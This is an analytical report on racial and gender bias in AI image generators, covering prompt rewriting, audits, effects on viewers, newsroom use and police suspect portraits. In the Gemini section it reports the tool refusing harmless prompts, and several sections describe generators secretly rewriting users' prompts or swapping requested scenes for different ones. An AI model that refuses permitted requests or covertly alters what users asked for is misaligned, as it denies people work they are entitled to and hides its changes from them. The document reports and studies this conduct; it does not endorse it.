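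DALL·E 3's 90% white share is also surprising because OpenAI had already tuned the rewriter by then. Baum and Villasenor (2024) found a possible reason in *Rendering misrepresentation*: the rewriter could add "diverse" when they asked for "a group of rich people", but it added nothing similar for "rich people" or "a successful person". All 20 pictures of the successful person appeared to show young white men. The rewriter may therefore have done more to diversify images of "a group of suspects" than of "a suspect". But Cordero and colleagues found that only 27% of DALL·E 3's doctors were white, so the product's results depended on the wording, the date or how testers accessed it.

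Later evidence doesn't show the improvement that OpenAI reported. Balestri tested GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026, and software labelled 97% of the people in its images white. The 67% figure is therefore a poor guide to the later model, but this doesn't prove that the product got worse, because the prompts and classifier differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI's April 2026 *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its September *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report how well the safeguards stop harmful pictures, but give no figures for race, gender or age.

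### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people three weeks after launching the feature. Users had shown that it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024).

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnic group. But the tuning didn't account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

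A rule that adds diversity whenever a prompt contains no race word treats "a German soldier in 1943" like "a football player". The system adds a request for people of different races, and the image model draws them in German uniforms. To avoid this, the system has to check whether the time, place or event already determines who was there. The same check matters for depictions of crime, because the setting limits who "a guard at Auschwitz" could be, while "a bank robber" could be almost anyone. The system must also leave explicit requests unchanged. Raghavan said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

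Google published no error rate and didn't say whether "tuning" meant rewriting prompts, training the model or both. Researchers couldn't measure the problem afterwards either, because Google had switched off Gemini's pictures of people. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested how diversity instructions affect historical accuracy in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, but had to leave Gemini out for this reason.

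OpenAI later reported testing for this kind of error with prompts such as "the founding fathers". GPT-4o drew people with the expected demographics 97% of the time, and DALL·E 3 did so 92% of the time. Another prompt was "a stereotypical Indian person", so a model could also score well by drawing a stereotype on request. The problem wasn't unique to Google. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that Adobe Firefly added diversity with too little regard for context, while other commercial models still showed too little diversity. Rewriting prompts with context in mind produced a better balance.

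Some critics say such corrections falsify the past, which is a fair complaint when a Black soldier is presented as typical of Hitler's army. Others say the corrections hide the fact that the model hasn't changed. Offert and Phan made this second argument about DALL·E 2 in 2022, writing that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". In their view, the technique protects a commercial launch and conceals racial injustice instead of confronting it.

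The signs are good evidence that OpenAI added words to prompts, and OpenAI said that it applied the technique "at the system level". Whether the second complaint fits Gemini is less clear, because Google never said what it had tuned. For an ordinary prompt such as "a burglar", only the second complaint applies, since no historical record determines what the burglar looked like. That complaint matters in practice because tests on open models show that the old skew can return when someone switches the correction off.

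### Black slave traders in Midjourney

Midjourney has produced pictures much like Gemini's, but probably for a different reason. In *When a black viking meets a black slave trader*, published in Africa Is a Country, Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens report running the prompt "British slave trader" 100 times in Midjourney 5.2. In 96 of the pictures, the traders were Black people, mostly men. For "British slave owner", 81 of 100 pictures showed Black people as the owners. The researchers published the results in 2024, after the Gemini episode, but they seem to have made the pictures around August 2023.

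Diversity injection could explain why some of the slave traders were Black, but it doesn't easily explain why 96 of 100 were. If Midjourney had divided the prompts equally among four racial groups, about 25 traders would have been Black. If it had added "Black" to half the prompts and left the rest alone, 92% of the traders in the unchanged half would still have to be Black to reach 96%. Injection alone could produce the result only if it added "Black" to almost every prompt, which would defeat the purpose of showing a range.

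The other explanation is that Midjourney associated slavery with its victims. Pictures with "slave" in the caption probably show enslaved Black people far more often than the people who sold them, so the word could outweigh both "British" and "trader". Many of the traders wore chains that looked like both jewellery and restraints, as if the model had merged the trader with the captive. The same researchers had earlier found that Midjourney drew white rescuers and suffering Black and brown patients, which a general diversity rule would not produce.

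Outsiders could test this further by asking for "a British wool trader". If those traders were mostly white, Midjourney couldn't be adding "Black" to every prompt for a British trader. But it might still add the word only to prompts with sensitive words such as "slave". Nobody outside the company can rule that out without seeing the text that reaches the image model, so association is the likelier explanation but unproven.

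Switching off diversity injection would correct the pictures only if it is causing the errors. If association is the cause, similar errors could affect other crimes with a well-known group of victims. For example, a prompt for "the perpetrator of a racist attack" might produce someone of the victim's race, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Can a hidden correction make bias worse?

In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch discusses 8,700 pictures that the organisation generated in spring 2024 with DALL·E 3, SDXL and Midjourney 6. The prompts named German candidates for the European Parliament and asked for scenes such as a speech or a dinner. DALL·E rewrote the prompts, and its programming interface (API) returned the rewritten versions, which ordinary users didn't see.

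One rewritten prompt replaced the candidate Martin Häusling with "a middle-aged Caucasian male" dining with two women, one Middle Eastern and one Black, and two men, one Hispanic and one South Asian. The rewriting added diversity to the people around the main character. If everyone in such images were counted, the group would look diverse even if every politician were white. Similarly, a diverse crowd of bystanders in crime scenes could hide a skew in how suspects are depicted. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age, with words such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic".

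Kayser-Bril thought DALL·E's pictures were much more stereotyped than those from the other two generators. This is weak evidence that rewriting makes bias worse, because the three products differ in many other ways and AlgorithmWatch didn't compare DALL·E with and without rewriting. It also chose not to count people by race, gender or age, because such judgements are difficult and automated tools are biased too. The article clearly shows that the correction was hidden, but it doesn't establish that the correction did harm.

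A later study made the missing comparison, though for national stereotypes instead of race. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They took GPT Image's rewritten prompts for four English-speaking countries and gave both these and the originals to two image models with no built-in rewriter. They then had another model describe the pictures and calculated a "flattening" score:

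score = (P + S) / 2

P is the share of the vocabulary in a country's descriptions that is distinctive to that country. S is the share of prompts whose descriptions contain at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. Rewriting raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.86 in a fast version of SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. Kangaroos became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs of the British ones, only after rewriting. The image model stayed the same within each comparison, so the rewritten text caused the difference.

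The study by Urman and colleagues is good evidence that a prompt rewriter can add stereotypes of its own. Policing and crime made up 20 of the study's 280 basic prompts, but Urman and colleagues don't report stereotype results for them separately. The rewriter's additions could also be mechanical. For example, DALL·E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father, and one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern child.

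### When the generator refuses

A company can also block prompts such as "a terrorist". This prevents the product from showing stereotyped images in response, but it also leaves auditors without images to count.

Urman and colleagues tried each prompt at least five times before recording it as blocked. Imagen 4 blocked none of the 8,960 prompts and GPT Image 1.5 blocked 105, most often in policing and crime, immigration and politics. No more than 20% of the prompts in any of those categories were blocked, and the researchers saw no major differences between countries. DALL·E 3's blocking varied far more by country when they tested it in January 2025. It blocked 72% of the political prompts about China in simplified Chinese and 50% of those about Russia in Russian, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries.

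Repeated attempts hide some refusals. A product that refuses a prompt 80% of the time still has about a 67% chance of producing at least one picture in five tries. A user who tries once will therefore be refused more often than these figures indicate.

Filters can also block requests depending on the race named, as happened with the original wording in *Physiognomy Revisited*. If this leaves few Black criminals among the finished pictures, the model can look less biased. Filters can also be oddly selective. Midjourney warned Alenichev and colleagues about prompts that hinted at nudity but generated the slave traders without a warning.

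OpenAI's recent figures provide little evidence about demographic defaults. The safeguards for the main ChatGPT Images 2.5 model blocked 15.4% of test prompts about extremism and 10.2% about wrongdoing. OpenAI wrote these prompts to provoke forbidden pictures, so they aren't typical requests. The percentages are consistent with test sets of just 39 extremism prompts and 245 wrongdoing prompts, and OpenAI doesn't break the results down by the race of the person to be depicted.

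Some newer models also change a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. An auditor who asks for a picture of a violent robbery might get one of two people talking in a shop, so auditors have to check that each picture shows the requested crime before counting the people in it.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

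Auditors usually work through an API because it lets them run thousands of prompts automatically. OpenAI and Google have returned rewritten prompts through their APIs but don't normally show them in their consumer apps. Companies can also stop returning them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began leaving the rewritten-prompt field empty around March 2026, before Urman and colleagues could include its generator in their study.

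An audit run through an API may not reflect what app users see. OpenAI warned in 2023 that ChatGPT and the API sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. Developers using GPT Image 1.5 could choose the model that rewrote the prompt, and Urman and colleagues chose a small one, GPT-5.4 nano. In ChatGPT, personalisation settings can affect the picture, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it eventually wanted pictures from vague prompts to reflect the user's location. The prompt "a suspect" could then produce different pictures for users in Lagos and Oslo, and an audit from a single account would miss the difference.

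Google, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, don't seem to publish demographic figures for the people their current image generators depict. When AlgorithmWatch asked about corrections in 2024, Midjourney and OpenAI didn't answer, and an adviser to Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, mentioned only "a number of mitigations".

Outsiders can also test open-weight models themselves. Anyone can download FLUX.2 [dev] and run the same crime prompts with and without a rewriter to see how it changes who appears. Developers don't always do this; the Qwen-Image-PE team didn't test its rewriter for this effect. Open weights don't reveal the training pictures, and a website that offers the model can add its own rewriter or filter, so an audit of the downloaded version may not match what that site's users see.

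## Effects on viewers, and use in news and social media

Experiments show that seeing a few AI-generated pictures can change how people answer a question about a group minutes later. It is much less clear whether the pictures change attitudes or whether any effect lasts. The experiments used pictures depicting jobs, beards and head coverings, not crime, so the nearest evidence about suspects comes from older studies of television news. There is also little data on how often news outlets publish AI-generated pictures of crime. The best-documented cases on social media involve real arrests and officers, and some of the creators clearly wanted the false content.

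### Six pictures and an estimate

As well as auditing SDXL, AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered survey experiments. They recruited US residents whose first language was English through the research platform Prolific. Participants looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each, then estimated a percentage. Some saw a uniform set from SDXL, while others saw a varied set from one of the team's retrained models. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. The last two columns compare the estimates of people who saw pictures with the estimates of those who didn't.

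| Percentage to estimate | Uniform set | Varied set | Effect of uniform set | Effect of varied set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six white people | One person of each of six races | No significant change | Less bias |
| Men among US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men, three women | More bias | Less bias |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Varied facial hair | More bias | Less bias |
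| Middle Eastern women with head coverings | Six covered women | Three covered, three not | More bias | Less bias |

The study's abstract concludes that non-inclusive pictures increase racial and gender biases, but the only experiment about the racial mix of a job found no significant increase in bias. The evidence that such pictures strengthen a racial stereotype comes from the questions about beards and head coverings. This difference matters for depictions of crime because the main worry there is that viewers will overestimate one group's share of offenders.

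AlDahoul and colleagues show the size of the effects in a chart but don't state it in the text. They assumed a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations when choosing their sample size.

Less biased estimates here also aren't necessarily more accurate. Only one person (17%) in the varied set of chefs is white. Someone who lowered their estimate from 60% to 40% after seeing it would have moved away from the stereotype, even if 60% was correct. Participants may also have taken the pictures as a hint about the answer, especially since they had to name the apparent race and gender of each person in the job pictures just before estimating, which people reading the news don't normally do.

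Telling participants that AI, rather than an artist, had made the pictures made no significant difference to their estimates. If each group had 135 people, as the groups that saw no pictures did, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also didn't include a group who believed the pictures were photographs. The result suggests that an AI label doesn't cancel the effect of a stereotyped illustration, but it doesn't show whether a label helps when viewers would otherwise mistake a picture for a photo of a real arrest.

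None of the pictures were about crime. The closest were those of bearded Middle Eastern men, since Stable Diffusion draws similar figures for "terrorist". But participants estimated only how many Middle Eastern men have beards and did not estimate how many are dangerous.

### Do stereotyped pictures increase implicit bias?

In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (2025), Sim, Brigham and colleagues measured implicit bias, which is harder to change than an estimate. Participants were told they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts for 12 jobs, such as physicist and nurse, and saw four SDXL pictures for each. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed the stereotyped gender.

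Participants then took an implicit association test, a reaction-time test that Sun and colleagues adapted for Sora's videos. Sorting words faster when words for men and words for brilliance shared a key indicated an association between the two. A score of zero means no association, and a higher score means a stronger one. Across three studies, the researchers analysed results from 1,881 people in the United States.

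| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only, such as books and phones | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four people of the stereotyped gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three stereotyped, one random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No picture task | – | 0.18 | – |

Stereotyped pictures didn't increase implicit bias. For the most stereotyped set, the 95% interval rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations over the group that saw objects. Sim and colleagues suggest that a short exposure may not strengthen an association that is already strong.

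Pictures that contradicted the stereotype clearly reduced bias only in Study 1. In Study 2, the reduction was significant compared with people who did no picture task (p = 0.049), but not compared with people who saw pictures of objects. In Study 3, bias was slightly higher than in the objects group. Across the three studies, the average reduction relative to the objects group, weighted by sample size, was about 0.11 standard deviations (95% interval roughly −0.01 to 0.23), so the true effect may be small or zero.

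These results are compatible with those of AlDahoul and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Seeing six accountants can immediately change someone's estimate of how many accountants are men, but an association built up over a lifetime probably can't change that quickly. Sim and colleagues also found no significant change in what participants openly said about gender and brilliance.

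Repeated exposure could still matter. In the first two studies, more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. But this is only a correlation, and sexist attitudes or some third factor could explain it as well as exposure could.

In Study 3, Sim and colleagues also asked people what an image generator should show. The largest group, 44%, chose accurate proportions, and 32% chose equal numbers of women and men. Only 4% wanted pictures that went against the stereotype, the one kind that had reduced bias in the earlier studies. Accurate proportions are fairly easy to define for nurses, but for suspects they depend on which official record the developer trusts.

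### Effects on judgements of real people

Pictures of invented suspects do more harm if they change how viewers see real people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested this kind of effect with pictures of financial managers. Participants picked who they thought was a financial manager from photographs of six real people: a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman. Some participants also saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of a "financial manager", 85% of which showed white men, while others saw abstract patterns. Those who saw the Stable Diffusion pictures became more likely to pick the white man.

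A similar test for crime would show people AI-generated images of criminals and then ask which of six real faces belonged to an offender. The result might differ, because participants may be more reluctant to use race when picking an offender than when picking a manager.

Generated faces can also affect judgements by contrast. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), raters scored AI-generated faces 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness on average, and photographs of real people 2.99. Participants who had seen the generated faces then gave lower evaluations to the same real job candidates. A picture of a scowling, dark-skinned criminal might therefore make viewers more suspicious of dark-skinned men in general, or make an ordinary man look harmless by comparison. The experiments on jobs and attractiveness can't show which effect would be stronger.

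### When television changed the suspect's race

The best-known experiment on how a suspect's race affects viewers is *Prime Suspects* (2000), by Franklin Gilliam and Shanto Iyengar. They showed Los Angeles residents different versions of a local news programme. Some versions had a crime report with a Black suspect and others had one with a white suspect, but both pictures came from the same photograph, with the skin colour altered. The remaining versions had a crime report with no suspect, or no crime report.

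White viewers who saw the Black suspect became more supportive of harsh crime policies and expressed more negative attitudes towards Black people. Black viewers did not respond in this way. The two suspects had the same face, so differences in expression or haircut can't explain the result.

Later work found that the effect depends on where viewers live. In *Where You Live and What You Watch* (2002), Gilliam, Nicholas Valentino and Matthew Beckmann compared white viewers from different neighbourhoods. After seeing Black suspects, viewers from mostly white areas became more punitive and endorsed more negative stereotypes, while those from racially mixed areas either didn't change or moved in the opposite direction. An average across all viewers could hide both reactions.

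These experiments show that a suspect's apparent race can influence some viewers even when the rest of the story stays the same. The same is probably true of a generated picture if viewers take it for a photograph of the person in the story. The effect is less certain for an obvious illustration, which isn't a claim that a particular person did anything. The studies also date from a time when local television was a much more important source of news.

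Generated pictures could affect viewers more strongly than the altered photograph, because Gilliam and Iyengar changed only the suspect's skin colour, whereas a generator can change clothing, expression and setting along with race. A hood and a dark alley might make a Black suspect seem more threatening than skin colour alone would. They might also make a white suspect seem more threatening, so an experiment would have to vary race and these other cues separately.

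### How long an effect might last

Most of these experiments measured people's responses soon after they saw the pictures, so they provide little evidence about whether the effects last. The best evidence of a longer effect comes from a study of online pictures led by Douglas Guilbeault. According to Neuroscience News, people who looked at gender-biased images showed stronger bias three days later than people who read gender-biased text.

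The study compared pictures with text, so it shows that pictures had the more lasting influence, but not how much of the original effect remained. It concerned gender, and a racial stereotype about crime could last longer if other news reinforces it, or fade faster if viewers recognise and resist it.

A direct test would give people a short robbery story with a generated picture and randomly vary the suspect's apparent race. Some participants would see an AI label and others would not. The researchers would measure views of the suspect's guilt and of crime policy immediately and again some weeks later. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 1,570 people in each group, roughly nine times as many as Sim and colleagues had. An effect that small could still matter if millions of people see such pictures every day.

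### What DALL·E 3 drew for the news

Journalists who use an image generator have to work with its defaults. Elhosary (2025), in *Pixels of Prejudice*, tested these defaults with 1,200 pictures that DALL·E 3 made from 300 prompts in August 2024. The prompts covered seven topics: poverty, migration, social movements, global health, economic instability, terrorism and the Gaza war. They didn't cover ordinary crimes such as robbery and fraud.

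Only 35 of the prompts were neutral. Another 35 deliberately framed the subject in a certain way, and the other 230 were *counter-prompts*, which Elhosary wrote to correct or explore the stereotypes in earlier pictures. Where the prompt left gender open, 75% of the pictures showed men. Where it left ethnicity open, the coders classed the people shown as Western in 60% of the pictures, Arab or Middle Eastern in 26%, Black in 10% and Asian in 4%. These percentages combine different topics and types of prompt, so they don't give the default for any one subject.

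The 1,200 pictures are also better treated as 300 sets, because DALL·E 3 made four pictures for each prompt and Elhosary found that the four had almost the same people and composition. The excess of men is still far too large to be chance. Counting each set as one result would reduce Elhosary's chi-square statistic for gender from 203 to about 51, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

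When depicting terrorism, DALL·E 3 almost always drew Arab or Middle Eastern people with aggressive expressions, often in a Western setting under attack. Cordero and colleagues had found that it drew mostly white people for "criminal". Whatever kept DALL·E 3 from drawing mostly Black criminals doesn't seem to have prevented the stereotype of the Arab terrorist.

When Elhosary asked for images of Western terrorists, the people in them looked Western and less threatening, but some wore a black-and-white keffiyeh, a scarf associated with Arab dress. The keffiyeh still linked terrorism with Arabs, even though the people looked Western.

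Roles in the pictures also differed by gender. In scenes of terrorism and the Gaza war, men appeared as soldiers, attackers and protectors, while women appeared as refugees, hostages or distressed civilians. There is little other evidence on whom generators portray as victims, and Elhosary describes the pattern without counting the people in each role. The pattern may also not hold for scenes of burglary or assault.

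### How far counter-prompts helped

Some corrections took four or five attempts, and others never fully worked. Elhosary repeatedly asked for pictures of hostages without guns, but the best result still showed a gun, pointing downwards. Removing one stereotype could introduce another. The prompt "poor Western happy woman" steered the images away from distressed Black women but produced exaggerated cheerfulness. Replacing "happy" with "resilient" gave a more believable result.

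Three changes to the prompt often helped: giving specific details of the person and setting, asking for diversity, and adding a word such as "resilient". Asking for diversity had uneven results. When asked for a diverse group of people evacuated after a terrorist bombing in a rural area, DALL·E 3 drew two Western-looking people and made everyone else African. A journalist who checked only that the image showed a mix of people might not notice that most of the victims were still African.

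The study can't show how much each method improves the average picture. Elhosary adjusted the prompts after seeing the results and often stopped once a set was balanced, and the coding didn't allow a statistical comparison between counter-prompts and neutral ones. Trying five prompts also gives the generator five chances to produce something acceptable. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed about 83% of the time, even if the new wording made no difference.

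A reporter on a deadline may not make five attempts to generate an image. The most specific prompts also require the reporter to decide what the suspect should look like. If a robber is unidentified, the reporter has no more basis for specifying a "middle-aged white man" than for accepting the model's default.

### Generated pictures in newsrooms

Elhosary names the French newspapers *Le Monde*, *L'Équipe* and *Le Parisien* as early adopters of visual generative AI, but the pictures studied came from a simulation, not published articles. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) write that news and other non-fiction media "increasingly use" generated pictures. Their entry is a guide to coding such pictures and gives no figure for how often these media use them.

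Their guide could help someone collect the missing data. It separates *representational bias* (which groups appear) from *presentational bias* (how the pictures portray them). Two trained coders agreed well on apparent gender and skin tone, scoring 0.88 and 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But the example codes for stereotyped portrayal, such as smiling and long hair, cover only women, so a study of crime coverage would need its own codes for residual cues.

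Newsroom rules usually focus on whether a picture is authentic. The Associated Press's 2023 standards on generative AI prohibit staff from using it to add or remove anything in news photographs, video or audio. They allow a generated picture when it is the subject of the story, as long as the caption clearly labels it. A photorealistic image of a robber generated to illustrate a routine robbery report wouldn't fit that exception. The standards aren't specific to crime and don't cover the demographic mix of people in generated illustrations.

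AlDahoul and colleagues' results suggest that readers can absorb a stereotype from a picture they know is artificial, so a label may not be enough for an outlet with looser rules. It would be safer for crime stories not to use generated faces of suspects at all. A picture of a police cordon or a broken window shows what the story is about without suggesting who did it.

Elhosary notes that journalists can use generated pictures to protect the identity of people such as survivors of abuse. However, the generator's defaults then partly determine what the survivor in the picture looks like. If an outlet used the same prompt for every such story, its readers could repeatedly see the same kind of victim.

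### Default or request?

When a stereotyped picture of a suspect spreads on social media, viewers usually can't see the prompt. The stronger the generator's stereotyped default, the harder it is to infer the maker's intent from one picture. Suppose a generator always draws a dark-skinned suspect when asked to, and does so 80% of the time when the prompt doesn't mention race. A dark-skinned suspect is then only 1.25 times as likely to appear when requested as when race isn't mentioned. If the default were 5%, it would be 20 times as likely.

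In August 2026, false portraits of two British police officers circulated after the men died in a car crash near Middlesbrough. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) reports that the faces didn't match the officers' real photographs, and the local force confirmed that the portraits were AI-generated. An invisible watermark indicated that they came from OpenAI's tools.

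Defaults could well have shaped these portraits. If the maker typed only the officers' names and asked for a tribute, the generator had to invent their faces. But the maker may have described the men or uploaded a reference picture, and the published evidence doesn't show which the maker did.

In other cases the central falsehood is clearly deliberate. *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes TikTok videos that the company Copyleaks discovered. Their makers took real footage, apparently from reality television, and altered it so that officers seemed to kiss and grope people under arrest. They placed the fake scenes before longer videos of the arrests, probably to keep people watching.

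A video model wouldn't normally add a sexual assault to an arrest, so the makers of the altered videos almost certainly requested it. Some of the people under arrest smile in the videos, which makes them look willing. The makers could have asked for the smiles, or the model could have added them to fit a kiss. The report gives no information about race, so it isn't evidence of a racial default.

### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

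On January 22, 2026, the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong that had been altered to show her sobbing. Federal agents had arrested Levy Armstrong, a Black civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. About half an hour before the White House post, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the original photograph, in which Levy Armstrong looked calm.

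The Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears* reports that Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert, overlaid the two pictures and concluded that someone had manipulated the second. The White House's post didn't disclose the change and had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* quotes an official's response to the criticism: "The memes will continue." Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to Fortune (2026).

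The tool used to make the change is less certain. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that Google's watermark detector initially identified the picture as altered with Google's AI. A later test classified it as authentic, and Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. The overlay proves that someone changed the photograph, but not that they used AI.

Reports also differ on skin tone. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* says the two pictures appear the same except for her expression. Blavity and the digital-rights group EFF describe her skin as darker in the altered version, and EFF points readers to a side-by-side comparison by the Guardian. Levy Armstrong also said her skin was darkened, in an interview quoted in IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*, and compared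 the picture to segregation-era racist propaganda.

Those accounts are based on comparing the pictures by eye, without measurements. A forensic analyst could compare the lightness of her forehead, the officer's clothing and the background in both versions. If only her skin became darker, a general change in brightness or file compression couldn't explain it. The forehead would be a better place to measure than the cheeks, where the added tears and changed expression alter the shadows.

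Even a clear measurement wouldn't show why her skin became darker. Someone could have requested the change or made it by hand, or an AI editor asked only to make her cry could have darkened her skin by default. Researchers could test the last explanation by giving several editors the original photograph many times with the request "make her cry" and measuring her skin tone in each result. Frequent darkening would make an unrequested change more plausible, but it wouldn't prove what happened to this photograph.

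The picture could affect a real defendant. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that it made her look weak and scared, which some people might interpret as guilt. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, didn't expect a judge to dismiss the charges because of it.

These cases aren't a representative sample of generated crime pictures online. Fact-checkers look for false claims about real people and events, which they can compare with a photograph or a police statement. A generic picture of a hooded robber above a post about rising crime contains no such claim, so fact-checkers would rarely examine it. But a demographic default is most likely to go unnoticed in this kind of picture. To find out how common such pictures are, researchers would have to collect a random sample of crime posts and count the people shown in them.

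## Police use: suspect images, line-ups and training

When police publish a generated face, someone may report a neighbour who resembles it, so the image can harm a particular person as well as a group. Some harms from police use have been observed in real cases, others have been produced in controlled tests, and many are still conjectured.

### Goodyear's two suspects

In 2025 the police department in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, published two lifelike pictures of suspects made with ChatGPT. The first, in April, showed a man accused of grabbing a student, who got away. The second showed a man wanted over a shooting in November. Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* reports that both pictures had a disclaimer saying the image was AI-generated and "does not depict a real person".

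Officer Mike Bonasera, the forensic artist for an Arizona police department, still interviews the witness and draws a sketch by hand, then uses ChatGPT to turn the sketch into something like a photograph. According to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025), the witness stays for this step, suggests changes and approves the result. Police say they use the picture only to generate leads, not as grounds for arrest.

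The main reason for the change was publicity. Bonasera told The Washington Post that most people ignore a pencil drawing, and that the April picture brought in a flood of tips. Bonasera first tried the method on old sketches. Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects* reports that Bonasera thought the generated portraits closely resembled the suspects whom police had matched to the drawings. Department leaders and the county prosecutor's office then approved the method for new cases.

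That trial is weak evidence of accuracy. It used sketches that police had already matched to a suspect, which are probably better than average, and the person judging the likeness had drawn them. A fairer test would use every old sketch from a solved case. People who knew nothing about the case would try to pick the culprit from a set of photographs, using either the drawing or the generated portrait.

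By December 2025 neither picture had led to an arrest, and there seem to be no reports of one in 2026. The many tips about the April picture show that the public noticed it, but a convincing portrait of the wrong face would also bring in tips. Goodyear may still be unusual. PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025) quotes law professor Bryan Schwartz, who knew of no other US department creating suspect images with AI.

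The nearby Pima County Sheriff's Office had more success when it used AI and a police sketch to make a portrait of a man found dead in December 2024, rather than of a suspect. ABC15 (2025) reports that a tip arrived within hours of the portrait's release, and officials then confirmed that the man was Ronald Woolf. The sketch artist could presumably work from the body instead of a witness's memory. Investigators could check the tip against the body, so a wrong name would have done little harm.

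### How a default gets into the portrait

A demographic default can enter a suspect's portrait even when a witness and an artist have supplied much of the face:

1. The witness describes what they remember, such as a man of about 30 with a moustache and a hood. They may not have noticed the ears, the eye colour or the exact shade of skin.
2. The artist draws those features and can leave the rest faint or blank. A pencil drawing has no skin colour.
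3. The generator has to fill in the blanks, as it does with any incomplete prompt.
4. The witness corrects whatever looks wrong, but can't reliably correct a detail they never saw.
5. The public sees a sharp face in which remembered and invented details look equally certain.

Witnesses usually mention a suspect's race and gender, so the model's defaults may matter more for age, skin shade and expression. If a witness doesn't mention race, a colourless sketch might well produce a white man, since GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only white people for neutral prompts. But the word "suspect" could push the picture towards darker skin. Researchers could test this by uploading the same pencil sketches many times, asking for "a realistic photo of this man" half the time and "a realistic photo of this suspect" the other half, and measuring the skin tone in each set.

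Phoenix New Times placed Goodyear's first portrait beside an AI-generated action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted one day earlier, and the two faces look strikingly alike. This gives some reason for concern because the generator may have given two different men much the same face, although the witness may have described a man who looked like Bonasera. Comparing the portrait with the original pencil drawing would show which features the generator added.

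A picture of this kind therefore always contains invented detail, but nobody has reported that Goodyear's portraits led police to an innocent person, which is the harm critics fear most. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Phoenix New Times that a picture with several small errors is the real danger, because people would notice if a picture was far off. Small errors might make the picture look less like the culprit and more like someone else.

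### Memory, and the faults of older sketches

Xiang (2023), in *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified*, describes a program that two developers built with DALL-E 2 at a hackathon in December 2022 to save the two or three hours a sketch usually takes. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Xiang that a composite can replace a witness's hazy memory of the real face, and that a more realistic picture makes this worse.

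An error in an AI-generated suspect portrait can spread through the investigation. Suppose the generator adds a narrow jaw and the witness approves the picture. A month later, the witness sees photographs of possible suspects and picks a man with a narrow jaw. The portrait may have caused that choice, even though the choice looks like independent confirmation of the portrait.

Older methods have a similar problem. In *Building Face Composites Can Harm Lineup Identification Performance* (2005), Wells, Charman and Olson found that people who had built a composite face were much worse at picking the right person later. Later research is more mixed, and a meta-analysis by Tredoux and colleagues (2021) found no reliable harm overall. Composites are also often poor likenesses, partly because people recognise faces as wholes but have to describe them one feature at a time.

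A hand-drawn sketch is not a safe standard of comparison, but it has the advantage of looking uncertain. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that a sketch's roughness is good because it may reflect the best that memory can offer. A photorealistic portrait made from a sketch contains no more of the witness's memory than the sketch does, unless the witness adds something while revising it. That is possible, since Bonasera says the more detailed pictures help witnesses clarify facial features.

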